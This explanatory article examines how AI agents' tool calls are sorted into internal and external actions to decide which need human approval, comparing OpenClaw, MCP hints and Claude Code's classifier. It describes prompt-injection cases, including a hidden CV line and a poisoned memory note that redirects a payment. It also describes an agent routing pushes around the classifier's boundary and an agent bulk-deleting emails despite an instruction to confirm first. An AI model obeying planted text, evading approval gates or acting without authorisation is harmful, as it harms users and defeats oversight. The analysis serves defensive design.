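# Classifying AI agents' actions by side effects to decide which need human approval

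## What is a side effect of an agent's action?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and reads the result until it has finished a task. Its actions range from opening a file or searching the web to sending an email or paying a bill. Whoever deploys an agent must decide which actions it may take by itself and which need a person's approval. A popular approach sorts actions by where their effects occur. Internal actions, such as reading, drafting and taking notes, stay on the user's side of some boundary, and the agent takes them freely. External actions, such as sending, publishing and paying, cross the boundary and need approval. Whether anyone can draw that boundary coherently depends on what counts as an effect. Programmers have long called the relevant effects "side effects".

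### How an agent acts

Suppose a user asks an agent to draft, but not send, a reply to a supplier about a disputed invoice for 48,000 euros. The agent's language model can only produce text, so it cannot open the mailbox itself. Instead, it writes a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with certain arguments, such as a function that fetches the supplier's latest message. The ordinary software around the model, called the harness, then carries out the call, blocks it or pauses it. *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, a student guide from Florida Atlantic University, reduces this mechanism to six lines of code. As long as the model's output is a tool call, the code runs the tool, adds the result to the list of messages and queries the model again.

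*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. The model answers with either a final message or a tool call. After a tool call, the harness appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds. The whole prompt must fit into the context window, the most text a model can handle at once, measured in word fragments called tokens. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Anything the agent should still have next week must be saved outside the window in a file or database, called the agent's memory.

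Once the harness has fetched the supplier's email, the email's text sits in the same window as the user's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Someone can therefore steer an agent by planting a sentence in a web page, file or message that it reads, an attack called prompt injection. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Databases were vulnerable for years to a similar attack, SQL injection, until engineers found a way to keep commands and data strictly apart. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever be fixed as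 completely, and advises developers to use ordinary software to limit what a misled model can do.

The approval gate is one such limit. It is a rule in the harness that pauses a tool call until a person or an automatic checker decides on it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, call the resulting prompt the main point at which human judgement enters an agent's work. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent systems in production as of April 2026 and found runtime approval in 15 of them. Several coding agents now offer an automatic mode, in which a separate checker, typically another language model, checks from the user's request and the context whether the user authorised the proposed action (*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission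 checking in coding agents*, 2026). In either case the gate is in the harness, so planted text that has misled the agent does not by itself switch the gate off, but the gate's effectiveness still depends on the rule that selects which calls to pause.

### What programmers mean by a side effect

*Side effects* (Cafiero, 2025), a chapter for beginning programmers, distinguishes pure functions from impure ones. A pure function takes arguments, returns a result and does nothing else that anyone could notice. Cafiero's example takes a number n and returns n + 1. An impure function has side effects. For example, `get_price` prompts the user for an asking price, displays an error message if the price is a dollar or less, and returns the number.

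Cafiero counts `get_price` as impure because someone at the screen can see it do more than return a value, even though it need not overwrite any data outside itself. Under the textbook definition, then, a pure function must change nothing outside itself and show nothing except its result, and a function can violate either requirement without violating the other. For agents, the useful reading is the broad one, in which a side effect is any change or signal that an action leaves behind besides the result it returns. An observer is whoever or whatever can notice the side effect, whether a person, another program or a later session of the same agent.

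Read strictly, this definition leaves an agent with no pure actions, so the class of "internal" actions would be empty if "internal" meant "without side effects". Even adding one to a number takes time and electricity, which programmers by convention ignore. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, lists purchases, emails, deleted files, web requests that contain sensitive data, wider access permissions and work handed to a second agent as side effects. It also lists merely generating tokens, because this can also use up the user's time and money.

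An internal action therefore has to be one whose effects stay inside a boundary, and somebody has to choose the boundary. It could run around the current session, the user's laptop or the whole company. A note in a folder that colleagues share is outside the second of these and inside the third. (Programming-language researchers have a strict version of the same idea in effect types, which list the effects a piece of code may have.)

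Agents also differ from textbook functions in how they use a call's result. In most programs, code written in advance determines what happens to a returned number or string. In an agent, the result is added to the model's prompt and can change what the model does next. A call with little or no side effect of its own can therefore lead to a large one a few steps later.

### Four questions in one word

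The proposal being tested is that an agent takes internal actions freely and waits for approval before taking external ones. Some agents already operate under a version of this rule. For example, OpenClaw is a self-hosted assistant that people reach through chat apps, and its file of standing instructions, *AGENTS.md*, states the rule in fewer than forty words.

The rule appeals largely because it is short enough to fit in a prompt and easy to remember. It also reduces interruptions. Wang and colleagues point out that a coding agent doing a single job, such as reworking login code, may stop to ask dozens of times, because each file change and command needs its own approval, until users turn into "OK-button machines". OpenAI likewise warns that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could teach users to confirm everything automatically. The rule also resembles what people tell a new human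 assistant: look at whatever you need, write a draft, and show me before it goes out. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the same division as an example of a sensible setting, in which the agent may always read the user's calendar but needs approval to send an invitation.

The calendar example works because four different questions happen to get matching answers:

- Does the action change state, meaning any stored data or other condition that persists afterwards?
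- Who can observe it?
- Can anyone undo it?
- Did the user authorise it?

Reading a calendar changes almost nothing, shows nothing to outsiders, leaves nothing to undo and is what the user expects. Sending an invitation adds an entry to someone else's calendar, and that person sees it. Cancelling the invitation does not make them forget it, and the user may not have wanted it sent. Two categories of action are enough when the amount of change, visibility to others, reversibility and the user's expectations vary together, as they do here.

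Changing state, being irreversible and being visible to outsiders often don't occur together. OpenAI gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop." The deletion changes state and can't be reversed without a backup, but no one outside the user's machine can observe it. A rule that covers only what leaves the machine would therefore allow the deletion, though a rule against irreversible actions would stop it. OpenClaw's instructions cover this case with a separate line about destructive commands, which adds a second criterion to the distinction between internal and external actions.

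People who have tried to classify agents' tools more carefully have used several scales. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* reports on a workshop that the US standards institute held with about 140 experts in January 2025. The participants proposed seven approaches, based on criteria such as whether a tool can write or only read, whether its effects persist, whether they are reversible, how well anyone can monitor them, and how much discretion the agent has in using the tool. Some participants suggested combining several approaches as a promising direction for future work, and NIST did not choose a single one.

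Authorisation is not among the seven, though the question about the agent's discretion comes close. The omission makes sense because authorisation depends on the particular action and what the particular user wanted, so a label on the tool cannot show whether an action is authorised. Sometimes even the full details of the call are not enough. In a scenario from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only summary totals. Planted text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv, and the agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name looks harmless. But sending the file is forbidden because of where its contents came from, several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative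 violation, in contrast to a local one, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, which a reviewer can spot in the call itself.

An action that is harmless when it runs can have a deferred effect, which occurs when another program or session later reads or runs what the action stored. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes an automatic approver for coding agents that separately assesses immediate effects, deferred effects and what the user authorised.

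### The disputed invoice

Working through the whole invoice task introduced at the beginning shows how the four questions differ. The case is fictional, but each step is ordinary office work.

The agent reads the supplier's email. It searches the web for the supplier's name and the disputed clause to see whether other customers have had the same dispute. It writes a reply and saves it as a draft in a mailbox that the user shares with colleagues. The email also says that the supplier has changed banks and asks customers to update their records, so the agent saves the "new bank account" to its memory. It sends nothing, as the user asked. A week later, another session of the agent, with a fresh context window but the same memory, has to pay an invoice from this supplier. It finds the note and pays into the new account.

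| Step | Does it change state? | Who can observe it? | Can anyone undo it? | Did the user authorise it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the email | Barely: the mailbox may mark it as read | On the face of it, nobody outside | Little to undo | Yes |
| Search the web | Nothing the user would notice | The search provider | No, the query has gone | Not in so many words |
| Save the draft | Yes | Colleagues with access to the mailbox | Yes, unless someone has already read or sent it | Yes, though not the shared location |
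| Write the account to memory | Yes | Later sessions of the agent | Yes, until a session acts on it | No |
| Pay the invoice | Yes | The banks and whoever holds the account | Often not | The payment, perhaps; the change of account, no |

Only the payment looks external, so under the proposed rule it is the only step that waits for approval. The approver sees a known supplier, a plausible amount and an account number. The reason to doubt the account number is in an email read in a different session a week earlier, and an approval prompt that shows only the pending payment leaves it out.

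The email may be genuine, since suppliers do change banks, and an honest supplier would word the request much as a fraudster would. The agent can therefore go wrong just by doing what a polite business letter asks, without a hidden command like the one in the CV. IC3, the FBI's centre for reports of internet crime, puts 2025 losses from business email compromise, which includes bogus payment requests sent by email, at $3 billion.

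If the account does belong to a fraudster, the note was the decisive step. No one questioned it because taking notes feels like thinking, and not only to hurried users. When NIST sorted tools by function, it put memory under "reasoning", separate from the tools a model uses to directly affect its environment.

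## Which actions do today's agents run freely, and which do they ask about?

Developers have implemented the distinction between internal and external actions in several ways. OpenClaw puts it in the agent's written instructions. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard through which agents discover and call tools run by others, lets providers label their tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sorts tool calls in the harness. The three schemes were designed for different products, but all can be applied to the disputed invoice, and their classifications differ at least partly on each of its five steps.

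### OpenClaw's written rule

The setup steps in OpenClaw's *Default AGENTS.md* have the user copy the file that contains the rule into the agent's workspace, the folder where the agent works and keeps its notes.

OpenClaw added a rule about internal and external actions to its template between 19 December 2025 and 3 January 2026. The template already had safety lines about leaking private data and running destructive commands. Under the new section, headed "External vs Internal", the agent may freely read files, explore, organise, learn, search the web, check calendars and work within its workspace. It must ask before it sends emails, tweets or public posts, before "anything that leaves the machine", and whenever it is uncertain.

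A web search leaves the machine because the query goes to a search company's servers. In the invoice task, the query includes the supplier's name and the disputed clause. Reading a file can also send data out, because OpenClaw typically relies on a model run by another company. IMDA, Singapore's media and communications regulator, warns that this company may, without the user realising it, receive the files and emails OpenClaw can access. Taken literally, the rule therefore requires approval for nearly everything the agent does. OpenClaw's developers presumably meant something narrower, such as messages addressed to other people.

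Even the narrower reading conflicts with a later permission in the same file, which lets the agent "commit and push your own changes" without asking. A commit is a saved snapshot of files in Git, the usual software for tracking versions, and pushing copies it to another computer, often a hosting service such as GitHub. Who can read it there depends on whether the repository, the project's stored history, is private, shared or public. The December template recommended keeping the workspace in a repository, "ideally private", as a backup of the agent's identity and notes. A push may therefore include anything the agent has written down about its user.

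OpenClaw's documentation still had the first wording on 8 July 2026, but by 13 August its *AGENTS.md template* had a new one. The new rule probably arrived in or around OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026), because the notes for that release list another change found only in the rewritten file, the move of local tool notes into AGENTS.md.

The agent may still read and search freely, and it may now do anything else the user asks for, including sending messages, emails and posts. It asks first only about "public or outbound actions the user did not request". Under the first wording, a user who told the agent to email a colleague would then have to confirm the email, whereas now the request counts as approval. But OpenClaw also dropped both lines that told the agent to ask when in doubt, and the line on destructive commands now covers only destructive or irreversible actions that the user did not ask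 for.

OpenClaw's rewritten template still lets an agent push its notes unprompted. That is an outbound action the user did not request, so the template still contradicts itself. One could argue that the user requested it by installing the template, but then "requested" would cover everything the template permits, including things that a user who never opened it does not know about.

Of the four questions from the invoice example, the first wording mainly covers who can observe an action, with a separate line for destructive commands. The second starts from what the user authorised, and observers and reversibility matter only for actions the user did not ask for.

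Both versions are just text in a prompt, so they work only if the model follows them. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, reposted an account from a user who told OpenClaw to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete emails in bulk. The user could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer.

### The four MCP hints

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the part of the harness that connects to it. Since March 2025, a server has been able to attach four yes-or-no labels, called hints, to each tool. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a March 2026 post from the MCP project, explains what the hints mean and how a client might use them.

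| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | What a client can do if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, as opposed to only adding | True | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | Retry safely after a failure |
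| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside entities | True | Check the output for untrusted content and flag that the call crosses a trust boundary |

By default, a client should assume that a tool without hints changes things, perhaps destructively, may do further harm if called twice, and reaches the outside world. In practice, many servers provide no hints, and clients differ in how strictly they apply these defaults.

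`openWorldHint` is the hint closest to the distinction between internal and external. The MCP specification gives a web search tool as an example of an open world and a memory tool as an example of a closed one. This accurately describes what each tool touches while it runs, since a search reaches pages that anyone may have written and a memory tool reaches only its own store. But the hint cannot record where stored text came from or who will use it. In the invoice task, the agent copies a stranger's bank details into the memory store, and a later session relies on them to make a payment.

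The MCP project notes that "external" might mean outside the company's network or beyond the local machine, depending on where the server runs. Two providers could therefore honestly label the company's shared mailbox differently, one as open and the other as closed.

The hints `readOnlyHint` and `idempotentHint` describe changes of state. `destructiveHint` distinguishes destroying from adding, so it doesn't reliably show whether an action can be reversed. A bank transfer, for example, adds an entry to each of two accounts and deletes nothing, so a provider could defensibly mark a payment tool as non-destructive even if nobody can get the money back. `openWorldHint` covers both where the tool reaches and what its output might bring back. None of the four covers authorisation, which no label on a tool can show.

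The party that runs a tool also supplies all four labels, so a server can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes the user's files. The MCP developers disagreed over this while designing the labels. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, agreed that the information would be very useful if a client could trust it, but wondered what a client could do with it otherwise. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title. The developers compromised by calling every annotation a hint, telling clients to distrust hints unless they come from a trusted server, and letting each client decide how much weight to give them.

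The objection is strongest against hints that remove a safeguard. If a client believes a false `readOnlyHint`, the user loses a confirmation they should have had. If it believes an untrusted server's claim that a tool is destructive, the user sees at most one unnecessary warning. The dispute hardly arises when a company runs its own servers behind a login, because the provider and the user are the same organisation. The MCP project still advises everyone to rely on network controls and sandboxes (isolated environments that restrict what a program can reach) for firm guarantees.

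By March 2026 developers had filed five proposals for further annotations. Two were drafts. One, written jointly by people at GitHub and OpenAI, was for trust and sensitivity labels, and the other was for a broader set of labels for governance and user interfaces. The other three proposals, `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`, were at an earlier stage. Several of the five address what Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", a session in which an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. An attacker who controls one piece of that content can then try to make the agent send the data out. Each tool may be harmless by itself, so the MCP project wants labels that help a client notice the combination. Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, objected to an early version of the governance labels because it was unclear what a client would do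 differently after reading them.

None of these proposals had become part of the standard when the Model Context Protocol's interest group on annotations wrote its charter. The charter lists six proposals, not five, and the original four hints as the existing set. The group can only recommend changes to the standard, which go through a separate process. The group's open questions include whether annotations should be able to change between calls and whether they should also apply to a tool's results. Both changes would matter for the invoice. Today a tool that saves drafts has one fixed label, whether a given draft goes to a private folder or a shared one.

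### Claude Code's three tiers

In Claude Code's Manual mode, only reads run without the user's approval. However, sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans now normally start in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In auto mode, a second language model, called the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* divides tool calls into three tiers:

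- Tools that cannot modify state run freely. They include file reads, text search and code navigation. Users can add rules that always allow particular tools, although auto mode suspends rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code.
- Edits to files inside the project also run freely, because the user can review them afterwards through version control.
- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web fetches, connected outside tools, new subagents and changes to files outside the project.

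For the third tier, the classifier checks the action against a list of forbidden kinds of action, then a short list of exceptions, then what the user asked for. Anthropic tells it to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer approach. A person gets involved only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so the agent is usually asking another model for approval.

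The classifier's instructions also contain an editable section called the environment, which lists the domains, storage, code-hosting accounts and internal services that count as internal. By default, the classifier treats only the project folder and the Git remotes (the servers to which Git pushes the project's commits) that were set up before the session began as internal. Everything else is external until someone adds it. A company can therefore count its own infrastructure as internal, which OpenClaw's phrase "the machine" does not allow.

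An agent that can edit the boundary can get around it. Before version 2.1.200, Claude Code also trusted remotes added during a session, so an agent could have added a new remote and pushed to it as if it were inside the boundary. Anthropic has since fixed this, and the classifier now also blocks the agent from changing where pushes go unless the user named the new remote.

Claude Code's rules for pushing code are much more fine-grained than OpenClaw's blanket permission. Claude Code may push to the session's working branch, a separate line of development. By default, the classifier blocks pushes that overwrite history, send secrets to a public repository, or change an automated deployment so that it would leak data the next time it runs. The same command can be internal or external, depending on where it pushes, what it pushes and what the push triggers.

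The tiers also differ in which of the four questions they use. Tools in the first tier run freely because they change nothing. Edits in the second tier change state, but they run freely because of where the files are and because the user can undo the changes. In the third, the classifier's decision depends on authorisation, destination and reversibility together. An action that Claude Code runs without asking the user may therefore still have effects, including ones that other people can observe.

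### The invoice under each scheme

The table below assumes that OpenClaw and Claude Code, which is mainly for programming, both have tools for email, web search, memory and payments. The MCP column assumes a trusted server with accurate labels and a client that requires confirmation before running any tool not marked read-only. The Claude Code column assumes auto mode with the default settings.

| Step | OpenClaw, January 2026 | OpenClaw, August 2026 | MCP hints | Claude Code |
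|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the email | Free | Free | Free, but check the text | Classifier |
| Search the web | Free by name, though the query leaves the machine | Free | Free, but check the results | Classifier |
| Save the draft in the shared mailbox | Ask, on a literal reading | Free | Confirm | Classifier |
| Write the account to memory | Free | Free | Confirm | Free if the file is in the project, otherwise classifier |
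| Pay the invoice | Ask | Free, if the user asked for the payment | Confirm, perhaps with a warning | Classifier |

The schemes treat reading the email differently because Claude Code also considers how the agent carries out an action. Reading a text file in the project falls into the first tier, but the agent reads this email through a connected outside tool. Claude Code sends calls to such tools to the classifier unless the user has already allowed them. The classifier would very probably allow this call, since the user asked for a reply to that email.

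The systems differ on whether to check what a web search sends out or what it brings back. OpenClaw lists searching among the ways an agent informs itself. MCP's hints allow the same treatment but warn the client about the results. Neither lets the user review the query, which here includes details of a dispute. Claude Code does check the query against rules about sensitive data and the user's wishes, but one that names a supplier may well pass.

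OpenClaw's two versions treat the draft differently. The first wording requires the agent to ask, even though nobody has sent anything, because a mailbox on a company server is off the machine. The second doesn't, because the user asked for the draft. The MCP client asks for confirmation because saving a draft changes state, although the change only adds something. None of these rules directly accounts for the colleagues who can open the draft. Claude Code's classifier might, because Anthropic has it block sensitive details from being written to shared systems when the user did not authorise them for those recipients, but only if the information it receives shows that the mailbox is shared.

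The memory note gets the least scrutiny overall, even though it may be the step that does the damage. OpenClaw's file contains an instruction for the agent to record decisions, context and things to remember. In Claude Code, the outcome depends on which folder holds the memory file. The MCP client would ask for approval because writing to memory is not read-only. It would also show a warning if the tool overwrites the old account number, which is destructive, but not if it adds the new number below the old one, which is additive. Overwriting would give the user more reason to worry, because the old number would no longer be there for comparison.

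OpenClaw's current rule lets the agent make the payment without approval if the user asked it to pay the invoice, even though people would expect a payment to need approval. The line about irreversible actions also exempts whatever the user requested. However, the user did not request the change of account, and the rule does not cover an authorised action with an unauthorised detail.

Claude Code handles the payment more carefully, but its classifier receives only part of the evidence. Anthropic removes tool outputs from the classifier's input so that planted text cannot mislead it. The classifier would have the user's request to pay and a call containing an account number, but not the email or stored note that the number came from. Anthropic openly accepts that if an agent acts on a job number the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked it up or made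 it up. The classifier might block the payment because the agent supplied the account number, or allow it because the user plainly wanted the supplier paid.

### The case for coarse rules

The simple rules are still useful despite these contradictions, because checking only a tool's name or a file's location takes almost no time, while a classifier adds a model call. Anthropic gives this as a reason for letting edits inside the project skip the classifier, and it sends other actions to the classifier only when the check seems worth the delay.

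Simple rules are also easier for users to remember. In Manual mode, the agent reads without asking and asks before most other actions. Few users could remember what auto mode blocks by default, because the published list has dozens of entries, with exceptions that depend on the software version. One such exception lets the agent reword the message of its latest commit even after pushing it, if it made the commit in the current session and adds no new changes. These distinctions probably prevent real accidents, but they don't help users much in predicting what the agent will do next.

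A coarse rule can also use two criteria and still be easy to read. NIST's six-cell grid combines three levels of permission (read only, constrained write and full write) with trusted and untrusted environments. A research agent that only reads the open web falls into a different cell from one that only reads a company's own documents. The grid therefore captures much of what `openWorldHint` adds to `readOnlyHint`.

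It is usually better for an agent to ask for approval too often than too rarely. MCP's defaults and Claude Code's short list of trusted places both follow this principle. *Principles of agentic interaction for open-source maintainers* (2026), from the open-source project Apache Magpie, requires human review of every state change and every outbound message. That is sensible for maintainers, whose job is already largely to review changes.

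However, the argument from caution applies only when a rule asks unnecessarily. When a rule wrongly lets an action run freely, as OpenClaw's may do with the memory note, no one is asked. Asking too often is also hard to sustain. During 2026, OpenClaw stopped requiring confirmation for requested messages, and Anthropic replaced Manual mode with auto mode as the default on most of its plans. Both changes give more weight to what the user asked for and less to where an action's effects occur. Ordinary software can check whether a file is inside a folder, but deciding whether "pay the supplier" covers a new bank account requires judging what the user meant.

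## Do tools do only what they declare?

Under MCP, the invoice comparison depended on the assumption that the server was trusted and its labels were accurate. Without that assumption, an approval gate can go wrong because a label is missing or false. Missing labels are easy to count because any client can request a server's tool list, but finding false ones takes more work because someone has to compare what a tool declares with what its code does.

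### How many tools have labels

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, took a census of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026, when it listed 18,688 distinct servers. They excluded about half because those servers had no remote address, and querying them would have meant running their code. They asked the other 9,234 for their lists of tools but did not call any. Of these servers, 4,838 returned at least one tool, and nearly all the rest failed to connect. The resulting list has 98,291 tools, with any hints their servers supplied.

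At first sight most tools have labels, since 74% carry at least one of the four hints. But a single publisher, registered as pipeworx-io, supplies 44,227 of the tools, or 45%, and all of them carry all four hints. Roughly four in five of its tools even have the same combination (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world), which looks like a template. Without this publisher, the totals change a great deal:

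| Share of tools with | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| A destructive hint that applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| A declaration that the tool is destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The last two rows are low for a different reason. Although 65.8% of all tools set `destructiveHint`, most of them are also marked read-only, and the hint is meaningful only for tools that change things. That leaves 12.9% of tools with a hint that applies. About three-quarters of those are marked "not destructive", and only 3.1% of all tools, about 3,000, declare a destructive operation.

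The census counted declarations, so it can't show how many tools are actually destructive. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, estimated this from source code. In 40 randomly chosen code repositories, they classified 319 of 1,519 tools (21%) as destructive, in a broad sense that includes sending messages and running arbitrary commands. Language models did most of the classifying, and two people who checked the results found that the models sometimes counted reversible actions as destructive. The two studies also cover different sets of servers. Even so, the gap between this 21% and the census's 3.1% is hard to explain unless many destructive tools are not declared as such. Yao and colleagues estimate that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive label nor a confirmation step of their own, though the margin of error is wide (43% to 88%).

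Servers that run on the user's own machine, which the census could not reach, seem to have even fewer labels. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 of them at random and tried to start each one once, without fixing it or supplying passwords, and 195 ran. Of their 2,766 tools, 1,626 (58.8%) had no labels, compared with 41.5% in a hand-picked set of well-known servers, so studies of popular servers make labelling look more common than it is. Every server in the random sample labelled either all its tools or none of them. A missing label therefore reflects the developer's habits and is weak evidence of how dangerous a particular tool is.

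Missing labels would be harmless if clients applied MCP's cautious defaults, but few do. Yao and colleagues traced the code of 41 open-source applications and developer kits that connect agents to MCP servers. By default, 32 had no approval step for an ordinary tool call, and 39 handled a tool call the same way whether or not the tool was labeled destructive.

Yao and colleagues also calculated what would change if every client asked the user before running any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive. They paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of 25 finished applications. At present, 60.7% of these pairs have no enforced approval. The stricter rule would cut this to 5.4%, and no default for missing labels can catch the rest, because those tools are wrongly labelled read-only or non-destructive. The rule would also interrupt users more often. Among tools that an automatic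 search flagged as destructive but that turned out not to be, the share of pairs in which the user is asked would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

### Comparing descriptions with code

Besides the hints, each tool has a description in ordinary language, which the model reads when it chooses what to call. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, tested whether these descriptions match the code. They treat a tool as a pair made up of its description (including its name and list of inputs) and its implementation. If F stands for what the tool does for the caller and E for its effects on the environment, the pair is inconsistent when

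F(claimed) ≠ F(actual), or E(actual) ⊈ E(claimed).

The first condition catches descriptions that claim too much or too little. The second requires every actual effect to be among the claimed effects, but it allows a description to list effects that never happen.

Shi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of undeclared side effect, which they illustrate with a tool described as "Search local files by name":

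- **Resource overconsumption:** the tool first builds an index of the whole disk.
- **State mutation:** it changes the permissions of the search folder so that any account on the machine can alter it.
- **Data leakage:** it uploads the user's query to a remote server.

In all three cases the tool still returns the right files.

Their opening example is a tool described as a way to look up the weather, which the agent calls with the name of a city. The code fetches the weather, but it also saves the city in a local usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query in an analytics event. Saving the city and updating the profile are state mutations, and reporting the query is data leakage. The agent receives only the weather report, so its prompt contains no sign of these other effects. The developer may have wanted only to improve recommendations, and might label the tool read-only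 in good faith, since it doesn't change any weather data. But a history of such queries could show where someone plans to travel.

To find cases like this, Shi and colleagues built a checker that reads source code without running it. For each tool, it collects the main function, the project's own helper functions up to three calls deep, and any sensitive operations such as network requests or file deletions. A language model then compares this code with the description twice, once to judge whether the two are consistent and once to judge whether they are inconsistent. If the answers differ, a third prompt is used to decide.

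The checker's accuracy depends heavily on the prompt's wording. On 400 real tools that people also checked by hand, the first prompt alone found 47% of the inconsistencies. The second found all of them, but about a fifth of its alarms were false. With all three prompts, the checker raised 8 false alarms among the 200 tools it had flagged and missed 5 inconsistencies among the 200 it had passed.

Shi and colleagues report from this sample that the checker finds 97% of inconsistencies. That is probably too high for ordinary use, because half the tools in the sample were flagged, compared with only about one in nine overall. If the checker misses inconsistencies in 5 of every 200 tools it passes, it missed roughly 380 cases in the full study and found about 83%. This estimate is rough because it is based on five errors, but it suggests that the study's totals are too low.

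The full study covered 2,214 servers written in Python. Of their 19,200 tools, 2,170 had no description, which left 17,030 pairs of description and code to compare. The checker flagged 1,907 of these (11.2%) as inconsistent. The most common fault was a description that claimed a capability the code lacked. Undeclared side effects accounted for 24.8% of the inconsistent pairs, or about 473 tools, which is 2.8% of all the tools compared.

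The 2.8% leaves out some hidden effects because Shi and colleagues counted each case only under its main type. One tool is described as converting PDF files locally but uploads them to an outside service, which is both a false promise and a leak. Another is described as asking for the user's explicit approval before it submits an order to a financial exchange, but it submits the order without asking. However, some of the 473 tools only use more disk space or processing time than a user would expect.

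### What this means for an agent with 30 tools

If each of an agent's 30 tools had an independent 2.8% chance of having an undeclared effect, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.972³⁰, or about 57%.

However, these inconsistencies are not independent. About 8% of servers (183) contained 60% of the inconsistencies, and 65% had none. Tools on the same server tend to share an author, a template and a style of documentation, and users usually add a whole server at once. In the extreme case, either all of a server's tools would hide effects or none would. An agent with three servers of ten tools each would then have only about an 8% chance of having any tool that hides effects (1 − 0.972³), but if it had one, it would have at least ten. Both calculations give an average of 0.84 such tools per agent. The true chance for a random choice of servers probably lies between 8% and 57%, and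 the study does not report enough to narrow that range.

A server's popularity is only a partial guide to whether its documentation matches its code. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don't believe everything you read*, compared the documentation and code of 10,240 servers and found substantial mismatches in about 13%. The worst mismatches occurred in 3.5% of servers with fewer than ten GitHub stars and in none of the 19 with more than 10,000. But the share whose documentation matched completely fell as popularity rose, from 53% in the least popular group to 21% in the most popular, perhaps because bigger projects have more to document.

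### Stale documentation, telemetry and deceit

A hidden effect may result from neglect, routine data collection or fraud, and each cause calls for a different remedy. Shi and colleagues did not try to establish intent, so nobody knows how the 473 tools divide among these causes.

The most innocent reason for a tool to do something it doesn't declare is that a developer added a feature and forgot to update the description. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked registry entries over 89 days and found that three-quarters of the servers observed for long enough never changed theirs. The study didn't examine the code, so some of those entries may have been accurate throughout. It does show that auditors would miss many changes if they rechecked only the servers that have changed most often. Rechecking the top 5% would catch about a fifth of the already known servers whose descriptions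 changed next.

Telemetry, the routine collection of usage data, is deliberate and often disclosed, but not always in text the agent is given. By default, Google's *Chrome DevTools for agents*, an MCP server for working with the Chrome browser, sends Google statistics such as how often tool calls succeed and how long they take. Its performance tools may also send the addresses of the pages they test to another Google service. Google documents a setting to turn off each of these, so a person who reads the documentation can make an informed choice. Under Shi and colleagues' definition, however, that disclosure wouldn't count unless the tool's own description repeated it, because the model isn't given the rest of the documentation. Whether sending such statistics should need approval depends on whether the user's boundary includes the tool's maker.

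A provider may also mislabel a tool on purpose. In September 2025 someone published a package called postmark-mcp, which impersonated the email delivery company Postmark. According to Postmark, the package built trust over 15 versions, and the next one secretly sent a blind copy of users' emails to an outside server. This took one added line of code. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September.

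An accurate label would not have protected these users. Sending email plainly has an external effect, so a careful client would have asked for approval. The user would then have approved a message to the right person without learning of the second recipient. An audit of any earlier version of the tool would have found nothing wrong.

Open deceit seems much rarer than neglect, although the evidence is thin. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) collected 67,057 servers from six registries and scanned those from four. It found 833 servers with exploitable flaws in their code but only 18 with suspicious tool descriptions. However, the scan looked for descriptions that could manipulate the model, so it could miss a package like postmark-mcp, which can have an ordinary description.

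### What a code check can establish

When a server runs on the user's own machine, a checker can read the code that will run. If the code contains an undeclared upload, the checker can identify the line. Proving that there is none is harder. Shi and colleagues' checker did not follow calls into outside libraries. When a program built a web address while running, the checker recorded only a placeholder, so it could detect that data was leaving but not where it was going.

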